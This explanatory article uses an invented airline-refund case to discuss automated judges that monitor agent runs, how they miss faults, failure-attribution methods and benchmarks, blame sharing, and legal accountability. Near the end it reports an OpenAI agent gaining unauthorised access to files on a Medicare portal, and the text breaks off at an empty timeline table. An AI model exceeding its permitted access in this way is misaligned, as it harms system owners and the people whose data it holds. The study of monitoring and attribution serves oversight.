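Having another model check the work could relieve reviewers, but whether this helps depends on what that model sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested automated judges on a simulated customer-support desk that issues refunds. He made 300 faulty runs by planting one fault in each copy of a correct run, using six types of fault, and mixed these with 100 correct runs. In one type, the agent skipped the required eligibility check before paying. If the customer was due the full price anyway, the amount and the reply were still correct.

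One judge, which ran on a mid-sized open model, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four types that left the reply unchanged. This looks like partial success, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore measured

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A judge that cannot tell the two apart scores zero, no matter how many faults it flags. The table compares this judge with one that used the same model but checked every step.

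| Planted fault | Δ, request and reply only | Δ, every step |
|---|---|---|
| Four types that leave the reply unchanged | 0 | 1.00 |
| Agent stops early and sends a holding message | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Reply contains an invented promise | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The first judge also flagged 33% of the correct runs, while the second flagged none. False alarms matter because faults are usually rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the first judge would flag about 31 of them along with 314 correct runs, and a person would have to check them all.

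Showing the judge every step was not enough by itself. When Mohammadi did this but asked only about the reply, Δ for the unchanged replies fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Even when told to check each step, the judge missed nearly all of three invented promises. A smaller model wrongly flagged every correct run. A majority vote of three judgements by the better model brought no measurable gain.

A judge that checked every step would have had a good chance of catching the refund error if it had received the fare page. But Mohammadi planted simple faults in scripted runs, and an agent's own errors may be harder to spot. The judge in that test also used a different process from the one that produced the faults, whereas a real reviewer may run on the same model as the agent. If the wording of the fare page misled the intake agent, it could mislead the judge too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that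 ten judges made correlated errors, so adding models brings less independent evidence than their number suggests. The airline would gain more from checking the ticket against its fare database than from having another model review the same page.

An automated reviewer can also make the human one less careful. Suppose the judge misses 20% of errors and the employee misses half. If their misses are independent, only 10% of errors get past both. But if the employee relaxes because the judge has already approved a refund, and misses 90% of the remaining errors, 18% get through, which is only slightly better than using the judge alone.

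Checking the tool's output also takes work. In the survey reported by *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by volume. An automated reviewer is most likely to save time if it points to a specific step and the evidence against it, so that a person can confirm the problem quickly. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this ability. It tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not show the user and locate the supporting evidence.

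Before relying on a judge, the airline could plant errors in copies of correct refunds and compare how often the judge flags the copies with how often it flags the originals. It could also put some of the altered copies in the employee's queue, with payment blocked, and tell her afterwards which errors she missed. That would measure how many errors she catches and give her some of the practice she misses when agents rarely make mistakes.

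## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When a wrong refund gets past every reviewer, the airline has to trace the lost money back to the mistake. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

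### What makes a step decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The action at step t is a decisive error if

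Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

When several actions pass this test, the earliest one counts as the answer. In the refund, at least three do:

| Step | Correction | Does it prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The intake agent notes the fare as non-refundable | Yes |
| 7 | The summary includes the fare page | Yes, if the employee reads the page |
| 8 | The employee refuses the refund | Yes |
| 11 | The checking agent compares the claim with the page | No, because the money has gone |

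The rule selects step 3. That suits an engineer who wants to know where the failure began, but steps 7 and 8 are causes too. The airline might gain more from repairing step 7, because a summary that included its evidence would also expose other misread pages.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to catch such errors misses it, they blame the later agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. For the refund, this rule selects step 8 if checking the fare was the employee's job, but the airline never settled whether it was. Shah's replay method, which looks for the last chance to avoid the failure, could select step 9. Three investigators using these different methods could therefore agree on everything that happened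 and still name three different steps.

Researchers score attribution methods on agent accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it names the right step. A method that chose step 7 of the refund instead of step 3 would get the agent right and the step wrong, since the intake agent took both steps. Naming the right agent is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps. If five agents shared 50 steps equally, a random guess would name the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. But an engineer who knows only that the intake agent failed still has to find out whether it misread a page or wrote a poor summary.

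### Ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to do the search. The error rates below are invented and assume independent errors.

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. It has all the evidence, but it may overlook a small detail in a long text.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. A false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 10% of sound steps, it has an 81% chance of getting as far as step 3, but only a 5% chance of getting as far as step 30.
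- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half again. A run of 12 steps takes at most four decisions and a run of 128 takes seven. If each decision is right 80% of the time, the chance of finding the step is 41% for four decisions and 21% for seven.

Binary search also works poorly for delayed errors, because the half of the trace that shows the symptom may look worse than the half that contains the mistake.

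*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides attribution methods into those that learn from data, check constraints or reason about causes. A constraint for the airline might be that every note about a fare must match the page it came from. Checking this constraint would expose step 3 directly, but someone would have to think of the constraint first.

Methods based on causal graphs first identify which earlier results each step used, much as a provenance graph does. They then follow these links backwards from the visible failure, which rules out unrelated steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, forward pass, in which a language model marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. The method also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an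 attempt that doesn't work. The two searches produce up to four possible causes, and the model judges which of them, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) argue in *BLADE* that such a graph shows where information came from but not whether an agent misused it. Their method, BLADE, estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, picks at most two, and checks whether the later step used their information properly. In the refund case, BLADE should label the link from the fare page to the note as a misreading and the link from the note to the summary as an inherited error. The final judgement uses these labels but still covers every step, because a local mistake may have been corrected later or may not have mattered.

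In all of these methods, a model only predicts what would have happened after a correction. Chen and colleagues instead rerun part of the task. They take up to three suspect steps, replay the run as far as each one, change the agent's input to steer it away from the error, and observe the next three steps. They stop there because they found that many runs fail even after a correction. Their test can therefore show that the agent behaves better just after the suspect step, but not that the run would have succeeded, which Zhang and colleagues require for a decisive error.

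### From the 2025 results to those of 2026

Zhang and colleagues also released Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which three experts spent about 84 hours labelling. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% in identifying the step, averaged over tests with and without access to the task's correct answer. On runs from a hand-built system, which tend to be longer, no method identified the step with more than 8.77% accuracy.

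Scores are comparable only when methods are tested on the same dataset and either all or none of them are given the correct answer, because datasets differ in difficulty and having the answer makes the search easier. The next table covers results on Who&When without the correct answer. Each cell lists agent accuracy, then step accuracy. Liao and colleagues ran their method on GPT-4o, and their result for reading the trace all at once appears to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues used Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options.

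| Method and model | 58 runs, hand-built system | 126 runs, automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o | 48.3%, 5.2% | 59.5%, 15.9% |
| Error propagation, GPT-4o | 74.1%, 32.8% | 66.7%, 50.0% |
| All at once, Jev | 50.0%, 24.1% | 64.3%, 50.0% |
| BLADE, Jev | 58.6%, 31.0% | 66.7%, 54.0% |

Modelling how errors spread helped GPT-4o a lot. But Jev found the right step in half of the 126 runs just by reading the trace, as many as GPT-4o found with the full error-propagation method. BLADE then found the step in five more of those runs and in four more of the other 58. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the search procedure.

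The error-propagation method may also fit its benchmark closely. Its rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that followed it, may reproduce the habits of the people who labelled Who&When. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three other models, step accuracy on the 126 runs fell to about 40%.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduced a separate benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs from three agent systems. When given the correct answer, the rerunning method identified the agent at fault in 66.7% of runs and the step in 33.3%. A similar method without reruns scored 65.9% and 30.3%. Rerunning therefore found the right step in only about six more runs. Without the correct answer, the rerunning method's scores fell to 60.6% and 27.6%.

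The completeness of the record made a larger difference. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the accuracy of the method without reruns fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. They report the gain in step accuracy from full traces as 76%, which is a relative figure. The absolute gain of 13 percentage points is still a strong argument for storing what each agent received.

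Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on another 1,044 runs from *Who&When Pro*, in which researchers had inserted an error. Again without the correct answer, BLADE found the step with the error in 80.9%, 56.6% and 65.4% of runs from three different systems. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make themselves. In 636 of the 811 runs from one system, the original files could also have revealed the altered step, because a log of instructions matched every event except that one. Guo and colleagues removed this log before testing, and other users of the benchmark should too.

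*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for a trained graph model, of 81.01% for the agent and 63.29% for the step. Its dataset has automatically generated labels and the model learned from such labels, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat BLADE on Who&When.

### Long runs and early mistakes

On the system with 811 inserted errors, BLADE found the right step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps but in 56.1% of longer ones. The accuracy of reading everything at once fell by a similar amount, from 74.4% to 52.6%. Some decline is inevitable because a longer run has more steps to choose from. Liao and colleagues also report results by length, but they divided 58 runs into six groups of 9 to 11. One run changes a group's accuracy by about ten points, so the groups are too small to show a reliable trend.

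Step accuracy also varies with the position of the mistake. In TraceElephant's runs from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, it was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early errors in these runs are often in the plan or an assumption, and nothing looks wrong until later work fails. The refund's wrong note, at step 3 of 12, falls in the first third.

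### Does the model find the step but fail to name it?

Low accuracy could mean that a model has no information about which step failed, or that it has the information but doesn't use it in its answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, investigated this with seven small open models. They trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether each step was the decisive one, then compared the probes with three ways of prompting the same models. The percentages they report are consistent with test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs from Who&When.

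On step accuracy, the probes beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and test set. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were as follows:

| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 14% | 7% |
| Grafting | 30% | 11% |
| Probe | 48% | 29% |

Zheng and colleagues try to get the information into the answer with a method called grafting. It relies on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. They found some heads that tended to focus on the decisive step and others that strongly influenced the model's answer. During a test, they use the first group to choose a step by vote, then adjust the second group to favour it. Compared with the best prompt, grafting raised step accuracy in all 14 combinations but lowered agent accuracy in three.

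Zheng and colleagues claim too much when they call the difference between probes and prompts a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The probes were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not, so a probe could do well partly by learning where mistakes usually occur or which agents usually make them. A fairer test would include a classifier trained on the same labels but given only each step's wording and position. In the file experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, a classifier that used only word frequencies did almost as well as the probe. The test sets are also small. On the longer runs, 29% against 7% is eight runs against two.

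Zheng and colleagues also prompted five recent closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The five found the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. The paper concludes that performance does not rise consistently with a model's size or capability. But every closed model did far better than every small open one on both sets, so any gap in small models may be narrower in stronger ones. Even so, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs but the right step in only 36%.

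### Is there a single culprit?

All of these accuracy scores assume one right answer per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested that assumption by having three experts work independently through 289 runs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to 60% of cases.

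Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of a correct run. In one example, an agent writes code before anyone has searched the web. One analyst expects a search first and considers the code a mistake, while another finds it a reasonable way to start.

Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so two of them might agree on where the trouble began but differ on how many later steps to include. They also had no shared description of a correct run. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a shared rule, and before any discussion the annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Those figures suggest that a shared rule improves agreement but still leaves much disagreement. The annotators of Who&When were unsure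 about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The final labels don't record that doubt, so some of the answers counted as errors on these benchmarks are probably defensible.

In and colleagues propose ranking steps by how many experts marked them. A method earns credit for each step it lists, with less credit further down, and its total is divided by that of the ideal ranking. Suppose three experts mark step 3 of the refund, two mark step 7 and one marks step 8. A method that ranks them 7, 3, 8 scores

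(2/log₂2 + 3/log₂3 + 1/log₂4) / (3/log₂2 + 2/log₂3 + 1/log₂4) ≈ 0.92.

Step accuracy would give the same method zero, because its first choice is wrong.

On this measure, applied to the top five steps, the best single model scored 0.58 on runs from the hand-built system and 0.81 on the others. Random rankings scored 0.24 and 0.42. In and colleagues conclude that the poor results came from earlier benchmarks, not the models. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that models often pick out steps that some expert would also blame. A measure that gives 0.92 for a wrong first choice can't show that they find the main cause. Still, a ranked list is more useful to the airline than one confident answer, because an engineer can check steps 3, 7 and 8 in turn. Combining models from different developers produced better rankings than asking one model three times.

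### Dividing the blame

If several agents contributed to a loss, an investigator could divide the blame among them. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) start with the gap between the best average result the agents could have achieved together and the average result they did achieve. They then calculate how much of that gap each group of agents could have closed by acting as well as possible while the others behaved as before.

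In this simplified, invented example, two agents handle a refund for a customer who is owed nothing. The intake agent can either attach the fare page and request $640, or deduct a $100 fee and attach no page. The payment agent would refuse the refund if it read the page, but it pays without reading anything. The table compares the intake agent's two options.

| | Page attached | Fee deducted, no page |
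|---|---|---|
| Loss | $640 | $540 |
| Saving if only the intake agent does its best | $100 | $0 |
| Saving if only the payment agent does its best | $640 | $0 |
| Saving if both do their best | $640 | $540 |
| Shapley blame, intake agent | $50 | $270 |
| Shapley blame, payment agent | $590 | $270 |

The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could improve, as SHAP does for features. With the page attached, the intake agent saves $100 if it improves first and nothing if the payment agent has already improved, so its blame is $50.

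Triantafyllou and colleagues set out several conditions that a fair method might satisfy, and some of them conflict. *Efficiency* requires the blame to add up to the whole loss. *Rationality* requires that no agent or group gets more blame than it could have saved without the others changing. In the last column, neither agent could have saved anything alone, so rationality allows no blame for either, while efficiency requires $540 in total.

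Under another condition, *performance monotonicity*, an agent's blame should not rise when it switches to behaviour that produces an equal or better result and the other agents stay the same. The Shapley value violates this condition. When the intake agent deducts the fee, it reduces the loss by $100, but its blame rises from $50 to $270. An agent designed to minimise its blame would choose the more expensive option. Some people might still find the higher blame fair, because attaching the page gave the payment agent a chance to catch the mistake.

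Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, *symmetry* and *contribution monotonicity*. Symmetry requires equal blame for equal contributions. Contribution monotonicity requires that an agent's blame depend only on its contributions and never fall as they grow. Since the Shapley value fails performance monotonicity, no method can satisfy all four conditions.

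Other methods violate different conditions. The simplest blames each agent for the loss it could have prevented alone. The total blame is then $740 for a $640 loss with the page attached, and $0 with the fee deducted. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every combination of the other agents equal weight. If any two of three agents could have prevented a $640 loss together, but none could have done so alone, it assigns $320 to each, or $960 in total. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that satisfies performance monotonicity but tends to assign too little blame.

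Triantafyllou and colleagues also address incomplete evidence. Their principle of *Blackstone consistency* requires that an agent never receive more blame just because the investigator doesn't fully know how the agents behave. It is named after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The principle is sensible for incomplete traces, but the rest of the mathematics is harder to apply to the airline, because it requires the best possible behaviour of every agent and the average result of every combination to be known. They tested their methods only in simulations.

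### Causing a failure and answering for it

Zhang and colleagues call the agent that made the decisive error the "failure-responsible agent", but their definition establishes only a causal role. Like Barrak's rules for pipelines, all of these attribution methods choose from the steps or agents that appear in the trace. The manager who allowed payments based on summaries took no step in the run, and neither did whoever designed the summary without a place for the fare page, so even a method with perfect accuracy on these benchmarks could not identify them.

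A person can also cause a loss without being much to blame for it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) refers to an approach in which the degree of blame depends on what an agent believed about how causes lead to effects. The employee at step 8 could have prevented the loss by refusing the refund, but nothing in the summary gave her a reason to. If the manager knew that summaries left out their evidence, he would be more to blame than she is, but the trace would not show whether he knew.

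## Who must answer for the outcome, and what an affected person can be told

An investigator who has traced the $640 refund to the intake agent's note still has to say who answers for the refund. Three well-known theories describe how an outcome like this can end up with no one responsible for it.

### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging each official by what she contributed, knew and could have done, rather than holding nobody responsible or only the person at the top. On this view, the employee who approved step 8 bears some responsibility, since the airline would not have paid without her. But she did not know that the fare was non-refundable. Whoever designed the summary, and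 the manager who accepted it as a basis for payment, had a better chance of preventing this kind of error.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's operator or maker responsible because one of them controls it or can predict what it will do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could predict, so Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of its actions. The employee could neither predict nor control the intake agent's misreading, so by this argument she is not to blame for it. The argument is weaker for the airline, which could not have predicted that the agent would misread this page but could have measured how often it misread pages in general.

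Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if the operator had little control. She calls the operator a *moral crumple zone* because taking the blame protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The employee is the obvious candidate for this blame because she is the only person who took a step in the run, and the log has her name next to the approval.

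*Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, warns against adding human experts to a chain "merely to absorb liability". But a crumple zone, in Elish's sense, can form without anyone planning it. The airline could have added step 8 in good faith and still created one by asking the employee for a decision without giving her the evidence to make it. Of the three accounts, Elish's seems to fit the employee best, while Thompson's is more useful for finding the other people who should answer for the outcome.

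### Assigning responsibility in advance

One reply to all three accounts is that people can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Whoever gives an agent authority accepts a duty to answer for how it uses that authority, including any errors nobody foresaw. Employers already answer for many of their employees' mistakes on a similar basis.

Under this arrangement, the payments manager who allowed payments based on summaries would have to explain the refund and correct the process, and the airline would bear the loss. The employee would answer only for whether she did the check she was given, with the evidence she had. Because the airline had never defined that check, she would have little to answer for.

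A person can be answerable for an error without being to blame for it. The manager might have taken every reasonable precaution and still owe an explanation. Matthias's argument is strongest against blame, so even if he is right, somebody can still be required to explain the loss and pay for it. That may not satisfy a person who has suffered serious harm and wants to know who did wrong.

The arrangement fails if the manager cannot stop payments, change the summary or see how often the agents make mistakes, because naming him then only moves the crumple zone from the employee to him. A practical test is whether he could stop the payments on the day he learned of a problem, without asking anyone's permission.

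### Air Canada's chatbot

A tribunal may hold a company responsible regardless of the company's internal arrangements. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, applied for the reduced fare, and did not get it.

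Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

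Moffatt's screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, and the linked page showed that it was wrong. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, but Rivers could establish what happened and who must answer for it without knowing why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

Air Canada disputed Moffatt's claims in general terms but produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that the airline had no evidence of a different fare and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight, before taxes and charges. A company that cannot produce the record of an agent's run might face a similar inference.

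The decision is only a limited guide to agents. It rests on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. It also concerns one wrong statement by one company's software, and such small-claims decisions do not bind courts. But the chatbot's mistake closely resembles step 3 of the refund, since both systems contradicted a page that had the right answer. If the airline's agent told a customer that a fare was refundable and she bought the ticket as a result, the airline would probably struggle to defend itself by pointing to the fare page.

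### Chains of delegation

When several companies supply the agents, the one held responsible to the customer may not be the one that finally bears the loss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* bases liability on contracts. Suppose A delegates a task to B, and B passes part of it to C. A has no contract with C, so B must check C's work and answer to A for the whole task. If C's error costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C.

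Suppose a contractor runs the airline's intake agent on a developer's model. The airline claims its $640 from the contractor. If the contractor's agreement with the developer limits claims to $100, the contractor bears the other $540, even if the model caused the whole error. Under contracts like these, who pays depends only loosely on who caused the error, but each party knows in advance whom to claim from.

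In a long chain, the person who made the original request cannot realistically check every agent involved. The DeepMind paper therefore proposes *liability firebreaks*. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top to renew its authority. An agent has no money of its own, so the first option works only if a company or an insurer has agreed to pay. The second option could have helped with the refund by making the payment agent stop before step 9 and ask the payments manager. He would still have needed to see the fare page, or he would have been in the same position as the employee.

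The paper also proposes that an agent pass on only the permissions needed for each part of a task, and that B send A a signed report on C's work. A would then check how well B supervises C, without inspecting C directly. A signature can show who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. The intake agent, for example, would presumably have signed "refundable".

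Two other proposals address parts of the same problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a permission for a limited time. The owner issues a digital credential that identifies both owner and agent. It expires when the permission does, and the owner can revoke it sooner. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) uses a learned score to set how much to delegate in each situation, and includes a formal method for distributing errors among the agents in a chain. Like Shapley values, these shares do not settle which person or company must answer for the outcome.

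Of the three, the credential would help most with the refund, because it would show an investigator who had authorised the payment agent and whether that authority was still valid. It comes closest to an accountable handoff, though the owner would also need to have accepted the duty to answer. None of the three would ensure that somebody checked the fare. There is also little evidence that they help hold people to account. *SBD* calls the DeepMind paper an empirical study, but that paper sets out a framework and does not test it.

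### The right to an explanation in EU law

Suppose the refund example is reversed. The customer's fare is refundable, but the intake agent records it as non-refundable, the employee confirms the refusal based on the summary, and the customer gets nothing.

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, could help her. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

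In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information, including a score, that indicated very good credit. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

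The airline could not meet the Court's requirement by simply sending the customer the agent's execution trace, because that would be a detailed description of every step. It could not ask a language model for a plausible story either, since the explanation has to describe what actually happened. The structured reports that Vineis and colleagues tested are closer to what the Court requires, but a report that labelled the wrong note as grounded would mislead the customer.

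The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it may be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. The airline therefore needs a detailed record even if the customer never reads it.

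### Which step is the decision?

Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so the airline might argue that its employee made the decision at step 8. The CJEU dealt with a similar argument in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency claimed to have decided nothing.

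The same reasoning could apply to the refund:

| What happens in the reversed case | Likely status |
|---|---|
| The employee reads the fare page and reaches her own conclusion | A human decision |
| The employee confirms the refusal from the summary alone | Arguably an automated decision, because she has little else to rely on |
| The payment agent refuses with no human review | An automated decision |

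In the middle case, the intake agent's finding at step 3 would effectively be the decision. This goes further than the *SCHUFA* ruling, which concerned two separate companies. But the EU data-protection authorities' guidelines require more than a token human gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who never sees the fare page does not meet that standard.

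It is less certain that refusing $640 is significant enough for Article 22. Denying a refund that a contract promises arguably has a legal effect. The phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was worth much less, but the Court was not asked whether the effect was significant enough.

Whether the customer has these rights depends on which step counts as the decision, but the explanation need not be limited to that step. The CJEU describes the "logic" as the procedure that led to the result, so a good explanation should cover every step that determined that result. For the customer, that means at least the note, the summary and the employee's approval.

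### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, including creditworthiness assessments. Airline refunds are not on the list, so the bank that turned down a loan applicant is a better example here.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

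| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, guard against automation bias and override or stop it | Same dates |
| 26 | The organisation using the system must give oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
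| 86 | The organisation using the system must explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

Of these, Article 26 comes closest to remedying the crumple zone. If it applied to the airline, the airline would have to ensure that the employee it named as overseer had the training, authority and support to do the job. Article 12 would help an investigator, but it does not specifically require a word-for-word record of what one agent passes to another.

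Article 86 appears to apply already. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the postponement for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may not be of much use yet. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list itself, which already exists. Both readings seem arguable. There may also be a grace period for systems already on the market. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*,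 by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Omnibus clarified the scope of that period.

Article 86 would matter most when a human makes the final decision with a system's help. Unlike GDPR Article 22, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so the bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But it applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if other EU law does not already give her the same right.

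### The UK's approach

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The change gives companies more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, companies must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

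Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. This test addresses the question about step 8 more directly than the EU's wording does. An employee who had the fare page and could refuse the refund would be meaningfully involved, but one who could only confirm a summary probably would not be.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also describes a "responsibility explanation" in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. This explanation covers who was involved in developing, managing and using an AI system, and whom to contact for a human review of a decision. The guidance does not itself create a legal right, but this kind of explanation most directly shows a customer who must answer for the outcome. An airline could not produce one from an execution trace alone. It would also need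 a record of who was in charge of each part of the process.

### What a useful explanation would contain

The airline could send the customer in the reversed case something like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | We refused your request for a $640 refund |
| Main reason | Our system recorded your fare as non-refundable |
| Evidence | A copy of the fare page, open at the rule for your ticket |
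| What would change the result | We pay this refund if the fare is refundable |
| How we decided | An AI agent read the fare page, and an employee confirmed the refusal from a summary |
| What we did not check | Nobody compared the agent's record with the fare page |
| Who answers | The payments manager, with a name, contact details and a way to request a review |

The evidence is the most important entry because it shows the customer that the airline is wrong. Without the page, she would learn only that refundable fares earn refunds, which she probably knew. Assembling the explanation might also prevent the mistake, since somebody at the airline would have to place the page next to the agent's claim.

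The table does not show why the agent misread the page. The airline could not honestly name a cause it had not tested, such as an unclear message from the customer. The customer doesn't need to know the cause to contest the refusal, but an engineer needs to know it to prevent more mistakes. A regulator or court might also want the full trace, the software versions and any supplier contracts.

A company may be reluctant to admit that nobody checked the page, but leaving this out would make the human review sound more thorough than it was. The airline could test the format by using it to explain a mix of correct and incorrect refusals to people, then counting how many contest only the incorrect ones.

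### When the affected party does not know

These rights are of little use to people who don't know an agent has affected them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

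Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), also from Information Age, places it early on 19 June Australian time and uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
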